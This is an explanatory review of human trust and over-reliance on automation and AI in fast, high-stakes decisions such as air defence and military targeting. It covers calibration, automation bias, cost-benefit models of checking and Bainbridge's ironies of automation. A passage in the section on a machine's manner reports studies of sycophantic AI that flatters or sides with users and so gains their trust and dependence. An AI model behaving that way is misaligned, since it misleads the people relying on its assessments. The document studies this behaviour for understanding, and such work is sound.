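# Trust and over-reliance on AI in fast human-machine decision systems

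## What a socio-technical system is, and what trust and reliance mean

Over-reliance on automation means relying on a machine more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Psychologists and engineers began studying it in the twentieth century among pilots, ship crews and factory operators, and now study it among people who work with artificial intelligence. The stakes are highest where decisions come quickly and mistakes can kill, as in air defence, hospital care and the choice of military targets. People often trust a machine too much or too little given its record, and someone who must decide quickly may not have time to find out which.

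Suppose an analyst at an air-defence screen is using software that combines radar returns, radio signals and flight plans. It labels a moving dot a hostile aircraft, and the analyst has a minute to accept or reject the label. The dot could be an airliner with a broken radio. This software is a *decision-support system*, which sorts information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that armed forces have used such systems for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to trace how a given input led to a given label. Some systems only organise data, some forecast, and some recommend a course of action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang keep the word "support" because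 everyone uses it, but they warn that it implies the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

### From coal mines to screens

A *socio-technical system* consists of the people, machines, procedures and organisation that produce a result together. Nobody can understand any one of them alone, so understanding the scene takes more than asking how good the software is and how careful the analyst is.

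The idea of a socio-technical system comes from British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, published a study of how mechanisation had changed work underground. Miners had worked in small groups responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method replaced those groups with large numbers of men, each doing one task, and supervisors had to coordinate them from outside. The new technology broke up the social structure of the work, according to the summary of the article in Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*.

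The 1951 paper covers only the first half of the story. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam where the men had revived self-governing groups at a higher level of mechanisation. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The regional coal board, which was then tightening managerial control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print. Trist concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise around it.

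Trist, Higgin and colleagues later provided figures from Durham. *Alternative Work Organizations* compares two coal faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On the first, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each responsible for one task and paid separately. On the second, 41 men rotated through the tasks and split a single pay packet equally. The first face yielded 3.5 tons per man per shift and the second 5.3. Coal height and haulage differed somewhat between the faces. After allowing for both, the researchers estimated that the faces produced 78 and 95 percent of their potential, which reduces the second face's lead from about a half to about a fifth. The absence rate was 20.0 percent on the first face and 8.2 percent on the second.

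The comparison covers one pair of coal faces, and Trist and his co-workers claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. Pay, rotation and supervision also differed between the faces, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The mechanism is probably the most useful part for the study of automation. On the first face, a quarter of all working time went on extra work that one group had made for another. Cutters, for instance, were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next shift to dig out. No group was failing at its job, no machine was faulty, and managers regarded the seam as normal.

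The analyst's setting also shapes what she does with her minute. Whether she checks a label depends partly on how many more are waiting, whether her superiors ask her to justify rejections but never acceptances, and whether the next officer treats her "accept" as a finding or a guess. A test of one user with one tool would miss these influences. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that military use usually involves several layers of people and software that pass information to one another.

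### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard definition of trust in machines. It defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". If the analyst knew for certain that the label was right, or if nothing depended on it, she would not need to trust it. *Reliance* is the behavior of acting on the label or leaving the task to the software.

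Trust and reliance usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the everyday example of a driver who claims to trust the car's navigation system in rush hour but stays on the usual route. People can also rely on a system they do not trust, which is more worrying in fast work. An analyst with fifty seconds left and no other source of information may accept the software's label even if they think poorly of the software.

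Some of the confusion in this field comes from differing definitions of trust. A second well-known definition, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which makes it an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues connect this to the definition of trust as an attitude. In their account, a person forms an intention by weighing her attitude to the machine against the risk she sees in doing without it. She can therefore judge the machine accurately and still rely on it when she should not, because she underrates her own ability. A questionnaire about trust will not detect this, so researchers have to watch what people do.

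*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual reliability. If the software labels nine aircraft in ten correctly and the analyst expects about nine in ten, her trust is well calibrated. If heavy rain cuts the software's accuracy to six in ten and she still expects nine, she overtrusts it, even though neither she nor the software has changed. Calibration therefore depends on the conditions, and a good average record can hide poor accuracy in some of them.

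### Misuse, disuse and their relatives

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses for the two ways of getting reliance wrong. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for a day. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

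False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is, and when it is rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, and the software flags 99 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 aircraft, it will flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An analyst who learns to dismiss these alarms is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will eventually dismiss a real one.

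Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so some bad reliance begins with the decisions of designers and managers, as it did with the miners.

*Automation bias* is a form of misuse in which people use a machine's output instead of searching for information and checking for themselves. It produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the analyst follows wrong advice, as when the software labels the airliner hostile and she accepts the label. In an *omission error*, she misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a hostile aircraft crosses the screen without a label. *Complacency* is watching an automated system less closely than its failures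 warrant. It can go on for years without causing an error if the machine keeps working.

*Deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work, is slower still. Trist saw it in the jute mills of Dundee in the late 1930s, where the reorganisation of spinning put some people out of work and left the others with less skilled jobs. If some years of ready-made labels deskilled the analyst, she could no longer read the raw radar picture, so she could not check a label even with a free hour.

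The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people lose confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm outperform the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported nearly the opposite, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement, and noted how readily people already take advice from search engines, travel sites and film recommendations. The findings may be compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms but lose it quickly once they see one fail. In any case, people have no fixed bias for or against machines that would let us predict how the analyst will behave.

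### Four possible outcomes

Once the truth about the aircraft is known, her decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection (disuse; algorithm aversion if her alternative is worse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error (a possible sign of over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

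An omission error fits the lower left cell if one treats the software's silence as advice that nothing is there.

A commission error does not by itself prove over-reliance. Suppose the software labels about 95 aircraft in 100 correctly and the analyst, working alone, about 80. If she always follows the software, she makes five commission errors, and if she always ignores it, she makes twenty mistakes. Following it is the sensible policy unless the information in front of her could have shown which labels were wrong. Counting only commission errors can also mislead. Suppose a warning notice makes her more suspicious, so that she catches three of the five wrong labels but also rejects ten correct ones. Her commission errors fall from five to two, but her total mistakes rise from five to twelve. That could still be worthwhile where shooting down an airliner is far worse than letting an intruder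 through, but a study that counts only commission errors would show the improvement and miss the ten new mistakes.

The upper left cell is also misleading. It includes both the analyst who checked the flight plan and agreed and the one who pressed "accept" without looking, and their results are identical until the software fails.

### The loop, the targeting cycle and the pace

Safeguards for such systems usually put a person somewhere in the process. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself and a person can stop it. If the analyst does nothing, the machine holds fire in the first arrangement but can fire in the second. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude from research on autonomous weapons that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they describe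 a concern that people will become "rubber stamps".

Her decision is also one step of several. The *targeting cycle* is the military sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Before a strike, people designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve a possible target. Software can assist at every step, and the output of one step becomes the input of the next. The commander who approves the target may see the word "hostile" but none of the radar data behind it. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. Much of the reliance on machines can therefore build up before the decision reaches the person who formally makes it.

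A *high-pace decision environment* is work in which decisions arrive faster than a person can check each one independently. The definition compares the rate of arrival with the rate of checking, so it sets no fixed time limit. If a proper check takes four minutes and a new label arrives every minute, a lone analyst can check only one label in four, however much she trusts the software. She has to accept, reject or ignore the rest unchecked. Four analysts could check every label, so the same stream would no longer be high-pace. Whether every label can be checked therefore depends on staffing, which is a matter of organisation.

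### What each kind of evidence can fill in

Researchers can rarely fill all four cells of the table. Laboratory experimenters can, because they plant the wrong advice themselves and know the right answer in every case, but their volunteers seldom have anything serious to lose. Experiments and war games with military participants are closer to real military work, though no lives are at stake. Accident investigators reconstruct real decisions in detail, but because they start from a disaster, they mostly see the lower left cell and cannot work out how often the same behaviour ended well. Records from hospitals, cars and software companies cover many real decisions, but they often show whether people accepted a machine's output without showing whether it was right. Theory can explain why reliance goes wrong but does not provide rates, and a test of a remedy is only as realistic as its setting.

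Reports from wars concern the decisions that matter most, but these reports are the hardest to check. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not independently verify the accounts they reviewed, and they add that without privileged access it is difficult to establish the software's role in any particular use of force. Outsiders often cannot tell which row of the table a strike belongs in, because people dispute who or what was hit.

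## Psychological theories of trust in machines

The model in Lee and See's review covers both a person's initial trust in a machine and how that trust changes. For example, an analyst new to an air-defence system already trusts it to some degree before she has seen it label an aircraft. Her initial trust depends on what she knows of its purpose, the complaints she has heard from colleagues, and her experience with other software, which mostly worked. A year later, her trust will depend much more on what she has seen the system do.

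### What trust rests on

In this model, trust rests on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does, including how often it is right and how predictable its errors are. *Process* is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. An analyst who has found nine in ten of the software's labels correct knows about its performance. If she also knows that it relies heavily on radio signals, she can infer that a broken radio might cause it to mislabel something. And if it was designed for the open sea but she is using it under a busy airline route, that mismatch should worry her despite the software's good record.

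The three kinds correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified as the bases of trust between people. The parallel fits benevolence less well, because software has no goodwill or ill will toward the analyst. Lee and See respond that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. They add that people may attribute motives to the machine itself when it has human characteristics such as speech.

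People usually develop faith in each other's motives last, after a period of seeing that the other person is reliable. With machines, the order can be reversed. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators read a description of an automated system's purpose, began with faith in it, and only later judged how predictable it was. People seem to base their trust on whatever information they have, and they are usually briefed on new software long before it has a track record. Trust with a single basis also tends to be fragile. For example, an analyst who knows only that the software has been right so far has no way to make sense of its first mistake.

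### Analysis, analogy and feeling

People can use this information to decide how much to trust a machine through *analysis*, reasoning from the evidence about what it will probably do. They can also use *analogy*, judging the machine by a familiar category or its reputation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to an alarm that had given false warnings. Gossip that understated how often it did so counteracted the delay, even though participants could observe the alarm's actual behaviour.

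Trust also comes from *feeling*, which changes when a machine meets or violates expectations the person may never have put into words. A boiler operator in Shoshana Zuboff's field research used to judge the furnace by its sound, smell and the colour of the fire. The operator felt uneasy after computerisation removed those cues, but had no argument that the computer was wrong. Lee and See think that feeling affects analysis more than the reverse. Analysis also takes the most effort, so an analyst with fifty seconds left will probably judge by category and feeling.

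### How reliance feeds back into trust

Trust leads people to rely on a machine, and how much they rely on it determines what they see of its performance. An operator who distrusts a system doesn't use it, and so learns little that could change her mind. If she trusts it, she watches it less, misses some of its faults and may come to trust it more. Two operators with slightly different initial opinions can end up far apart, one leaving everything to the software and the other doing everything by hand.

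The strength of this loop depends on the kind of machine. Labels stay on the screen even when the analyst ignores them, so she can keep comparing them with her own judgement. But an operator who switches an automatic pump controller to manual can no longer see how well the automatic control performs. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust in such controllers did not fully recover when their reliability improved.

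Trust also lags behind events. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation described changes in trust well among operators of a simulated plant, and the equation accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in the operators' reliance. After a fault, the effect on trust fades roughly as e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the fault and τ, the time constant, measures how slowly trust updates. If τ were one hour, 37 percent of the effect would remain after an hour and 5 percent after three. Because of this lag, operators avoid a machine that engineers have already repaired and rely too much on one that bad weather has just made worse.

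A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust in a machine more than a large constant error did. This seems reasonable, because an operator can correct for an error that is always the same. People also kept relying on faulty machines when they knew about the fault beforehand.

Calibration, the match between trust and reliability, therefore isn't enough. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the software is right about 99 percent of large aircraft and 60 percent of small drones, and the analyst expects 90 percent and 85 percent. She knows that drones are harder, but her expectations differ by only 5 percentage points, while the software's accuracy differs by 39. Lee and See also add *specificity*. Trust has functional specificity if it attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole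 system, and temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability. An analyst who trusts the software equally in all weather lacks temporal specificity.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a more demanding standard, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who knows that one label in ten is wrong but cannot tell which one does not meet this standard.

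### The person, the day and the record

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 101 papers from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust by source into a three-layer model, which Zhang et al. explain in a study of automated vehicles. *Dispositional trust* is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances; Pearson et al. (2016), for example, examined workload and perceived risk. *Learned trust* comes from experience and from what the person has heard about the machine.

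The layers help explain why the same error can have different effects. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose mistakes reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Drivers in the familiar city were more confident of finding their own way, so they had an alternative to the aid.

The evidence for using a questionnaire to reject credulous job applicants is poor, even though disposition looks like the easiest layer of trust to act on. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the machine's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs more work.

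### Attention, and why experts are affected

An operator can hold an accurate opinion of a machine and still miss its failure because she was looking at something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) made this the centre of their theory in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, overlap and that both depend on how people allocate attention.

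Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. For example, an operator who keeps a radio log while monitoring software has to look away from the log to check the software's output. Because the log requires regular work and the software usually doesn't, her attention moves to the log. Automation bias involves a similar withdrawal of attention. Once the software displays a label, she may stop searching the raw data, or she may look at data that contradict the label without properly taking them in. Each time she skips a check and nothing bad happens, the habit gets a little stronger, a process psychologists have called "learned carelessness".

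If over-reliance came from ignorance, experience should cure it. On the attentional account there is no reason why it should, because experts have limited attention too, and long service with a good machine mostly gives them a longer run of correct outputs. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in novices and experts alike, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency. Lee and See likewise report that when experimenters repeated a monitoring study with experienced pilots and rarer faults, the findings were the same. (The error rates from such experiments come later.)

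The theory allows that experts may do better than novices, because an expert who looks at the radar data is more likely to see what is wrong with the label. But her knowledge helps only if she looks at the data, and it doesn't determine whether she looks.

### When a check is worth the time

If attention is scarce, some checks are not worth making. A simple rule says that the analyst should check a label if

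p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the label is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong label, and C the cost of the time the check takes. The left side is what a check saves on average.

In this hypothetical example, a wrong label takes 100 minutes of other people's work to correct, while a check takes 4 minutes and reveals four out of five errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 labels if the analyst follows the rule. For simplicity, the figures include no further time for detected errors and no correct labels rejected because of checking.

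| Software's accuracy | Average saving per check | Does she check? | Wrong labels | Wrong labels she accepts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 minutes | Yes | 100 | 20 | 6,000 minutes |
| 94% | 4.8 minutes | Yes | 60 | 12 | 5,200 minutes |
| 96% | 3.2 minutes | No | 40 | 40 | 4,000 minutes |
| 98% | 1.6 minutes | No | 20 | 20 | 2,000 minutes |
| 99.5% | 0.4 minutes | No | 5 | 5 | 500 minutes |

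Once the software reaches 95 percent accuracy, checking its output is no longer worthwhile, so the analyst stops. When accuracy improves from 94 to 96 percent, the software makes a third fewer errors, but more than three times as many get past her. Accuracy must exceed 98.8 percent before she accepts fewer errors than she did at 94 percent. The total loss from errors and checking still falls with every improvement, because she no longer spends 4,000 minutes on checks.

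The break-even error rate is C divided by q × L, so it falls as L rises. If a wrong label could bring down an airliner, and that loss is valued at only 100,000 minutes, the operator should keep checking until the software makes fewer than one error in 20,000. High stakes therefore justify checking even a very good machine, unless the delay is itself dangerous, which makes C large too. Checking can also be pointless when q is low. If her only means of checking is the same radar return that misled the software, she will probably make the same mistake.

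### Is it a bias or a sensible economy?

Neville Moray argued that operators who seldom look at a reliable machine may be monitoring it about as often as they should, given the cost of looking and the probability of failure. He called such monitoring "eutactic". Several recent models develop the same thought. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She does best for herself by accepting whenever

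P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the AI's and her own chances of being right, λ is the effort of solving the problem, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth 2 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, a person who would be right 90 percent of the time should accept advice that is right only 70 percent of the time. She can know both figures exactly and still rely on the weaker judge.

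Holstein and colleagues then tested whether pay could change how much people relied on an AI. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants on ordinary pay accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the problem 50.5 percent of the time. When part of the pay was instead a bonus for any image they solved correctly themselves, that figure fell to 13.0 percent. Such a large change for a few pence suggests that participants relied on the AI to save effort. However, accuracy slipped from 64.3 to 63.2 percent, and many participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. Offering the bonus only where the AI was unsure cut reliance to 19.9 percent and raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3 percent.

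The cost-benefit view also explains why explainable AI has sometimes disappointed. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), explanations had often failed to reduce over-reliance because reading them took no less effort than doing the task. Such explanations leave C unchanged in the inequality.

A worker with no bias may still rationally skip checks that the institution would want, because the two can value success and failure differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a more detailed version of the checking rule that includes this difference. In its worked example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. An arbitrarily small difference in skill at checking can also change how a worker works, for instance from doing a task by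 hand to handing it over.

Even a person who calculates perfectly can make worse decisions with advice than without it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that this cannot happen on average when there are only two possibilities, such as hostile or harmless. The person then gathers information until she is sure enough either way, and the advice only changes how much more she needs. The proof assumes that she can gather information in any amount. The all-or-nothing check in the table violates that assumption, which is why accepted errors jump when checking stops. With three possibilities the guarantee fails. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill or likely to be harmed by the treatment. Advice can leave the doctor confident enough to skip tests that she would otherwise have ordered and that would have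 improved the decision. The guarantee also does not cover an air-defence screen showing enemy, friendly and civilian aircraft, because there are at least three possibilities.

Those who call over-reliance a bias can reply that people do not know how reliable the AI is and that what they learn about it is skewed. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answer, and who otherwise get a noisier and more favorable signal. Rare errors make the problem worse. If the software mislabels one item in fifty and a check catches four in five of those errors, an analyst who checks fifty labels has about a 45 percent chance of finding no errors. She may reasonably conclude that the software is close to perfect and stop checking, which removes her main source of evidence to the contrary.

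Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is hard to explain with a purely economic account, since an instruction to verify should at least sometimes change what people think is at stake. It is easier to explain with that account if people get no extra time to verify and face no penalty for ignoring the instruction.

The economic view probably explains much of how people decide whether to check, at least in low-stakes tasks where experimenters can change the pay. It is less convincing about the beliefs behind that decision. An analyst can weigh p, q, L and C sensibly and still go wrong because she estimated p from only a few checks, or because she took L to be a reprimand rather than the loss of an airliner.

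### What the machine's manner adds

An operator has little evidence for judging a warning light except its record. When she uses a language model, she also reads its sentences, and their style affects her estimate of p whether or not it is related to the model's accuracy.

Fluency can influence people's trust in a chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes earlier research in which people who mainly used chatbots felt confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". This is trust by analogy with human speakers, whose clear and well-organised answers are some evidence that they know the subject. However, a language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one.

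Stated confidence is more useful, provided it matches accuracy. If a model is right 95 percent of the time when it reports high confidence and 60 percent of the time when it reports low confidence, users can focus their checks on the low-confidence answers. Holstein and colleagues showed all their participants the AI's confidence. Those on ordinary pay accepted 73 percent of its suggestions on images that the AI classified better than people, and 22 percent on images that people classified better. Because every participant saw the confidence levels, the experiment could not isolate how much seeing them contributed to this difference. The wording may also matter, for reasons unrelated to evidence. Lee and See cite findings that "You should definitely do this" appeals to users with dominant personalities and "Perhaps you should do this" to those with submissive ones.

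*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, separates cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. A link to the exact paragraph of a source helps readers check the answer, while a polished chart can make an error seem less likely without changing its actual probability. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) over-trusted wrong language-model answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

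Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three of the questions wrongly. Participants could consult any other source. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes and not on the answer itself, and some always checked while others never did. Someone who can't tell a doubtful answer from a sound one has no better policy than checking all or none, so this pattern may not be a bias. Participants also had little to lose, since they earned ten pence for each question they answered. Earlier results on warmth are mixed. One study found that it did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, while another found that users put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser that gave worse guidance.

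People also tend to like a machine that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic model, one that flatters or sides with the user, 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted it more, both to perform well and to be moral. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" AI lower on respect than an ordinary or a sycophantic one. However, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement combined with great friendliness reduced trust, because users found it inauthentic. Flattery is therefore a more serious problem when users don't notice it. An officer who tells a model what she suspects before asking for its assessment may take its agreement as a second opinion, when the model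 agreed partly because of what she told it.

James Johnson, who writes on AI and military strategy, applies the point about human-likeness to war in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2024). Johnson expects soldiers to work in teams with AI-controlled machines and to attribute human qualities to them, with ethical consequences for how the soldiers fight. Johnson also suggests that war may become more dehumanised as people humanise the machines.

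Older research suggests how a human-like manner in software could affect reliance. In a simulated plant, some operators could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another person. The two groups delegated on somewhat different grounds. Lee and See report that this may be because operators see the final responsibility as theirs when they work with a machine and as shared when they work with a person. If a human-like manner makes software feel like a colleague, an analyst may feel that someone else has already considered whether the dot is an airliner. Johnson's argument makes this reaction plausible for soldiers, but it is theoretical and provides no data on how often it would occur.

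## How people and machines come to depend on each other

An analyst who loses confidence in her software can start checking its labels again if she has time, but her organisation may find it harder to stop relying on it. By the time the organisation has doubts, it may have moved the people who did the work by hand to other posts and taken on far more work than the remaining staff could do without the software. This dependence can build up through a series of sensible decisions without anyone choosing it.

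### How a tool becomes a necessity

Suppose an air-defence unit has 12 analysts, and each needs four minutes to identify an aircraft from the raw data. Together they can identify 180 aircraft an hour, which is all the traffic there is. The unit then buys software that labels the aircraft, and an analyst can review a label in one minute.

| What changes | Analysts | Aircraft per hour | Aircraft they could identify by hand | Share of traffic |
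|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software arrives | 12 | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| The unit reassigns nine analysts | 3 | 180 | 45 | 25% |
| New sensors double the traffic on screen | 3 | 360 | 45 | 13% |
| Out of practice, analysts now need six minutes | 3 | 360 | 30 | 8% |

Each decision makes sense at the time. The software saves work, idle analysts are expensive, and the new sensors pick up aircraft that the unit used to miss. The officer in charge can still reject a single label, but if she switches the software off now, 330 aircraft an hour, most of the traffic, will go unidentified. Identifying every aircraft by hand would take 36 analysts at their present speed, or 24 once they had regained their old speed, and the unit would have to find and train them while the traffic kept coming.

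Organizations sometimes lose staff before they come to depend on machines. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the Japanese and British armed forces struggle to recruit and keep staff, and that many militaries see AI as a way to fill the gaps. Staff cuts also came before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The US military's Maven Smart System has gone through some of these steps. It collects satellite and sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it, with a targeting cell of about 20 people, to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. Army leaders' ambitions then grew with this capacity, and they hoped units could choose or dismiss 1,000 targets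 an hour.

The comparison is between exercises and a war, and it also leaves out much of the labour behind Maven. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people initially labelled and sorted its data. Some of the work therefore moved outside the targeting cell, to people its commander does not direct.

Maven's speed seems to have been a bigger attraction than its accuracy. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite Bloomberg's reporting that the corps's analysts could identify a tank 84 percent of the time, against 60 percent for Maven and 30 percent for Maven in cloud or snow. The director of the agency that runs Maven has claimed that its models match or exceed human performance. A senior targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. If that estimate is typical and a headquarters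 plans for 80 targets an hour, an officer working without Maven would need two hours and forty minutes to approve that many. Older software may no longer be available either. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

An organisation can depend on a particular supplier or on the technology itself. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first on classified military networks, a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to loosen its restrictions on using the models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other models. In late October, however, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech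 Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, and cited media reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. The Pentagon was trying to replace one company's models with another's, which is much less drastic than going back to working without AI.

Having more suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but it also gives the organisation more models to understand. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in staff and facilities for evaluating them. The Pentagon's strategy also requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release. An analyst who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to learn this again for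 the next model.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is mainly about industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong and a human operator had to take over. Designers left operators the tasks they did not know how to automate. These tended to be the hardest tasks, and automation had removed the everyday work that would have prepared operators for them.

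Experienced operators can bring a process to a new target level with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may behave like a beginner when she takes over. If the output then swings, she has trouble telling whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own corrections. She also takes over when the plant is already misbehaving, which requires more skill than normal operation.

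Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't fully replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. A trial of new software can therefore mislead if everyone in it learned the job before the software existed, because the safeguard they appear to provide may be lost when they retire.

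Operators also need to know the state of the process when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly gets no such preparation. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the organisation installed the computer because it decides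 better than she does.

With much decision-support software, an air-defence analyst's task remains manageable. She may have information that the software lacks, such as a telephone call from an airport, or she may be slower but more accurate. Her task becomes close to impossible only when the software has all the information she has and uses it better, or when she has no time to use what she knows.

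Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that no one has thought of. Written procedures also have gaps, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the argument to the field's own remedies, including training and procedures, which can also make a problem worse.

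*Ironies of Automation* drew on earlier studies and did not measure how quickly skills fade. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who used AI. Operators also do not always accept the monitoring role. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

### Thinking spread across people and instruments

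Anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied whole crews instead of single operators. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how the crew of a US Navy ship found its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship took bearings on landmarks and reported them by telephone, another sailor wrote them down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No single sailor worked out the position, and the instruments and the chart did part of the calculation. Hutchins called such an arrangement *distributed cognition*.

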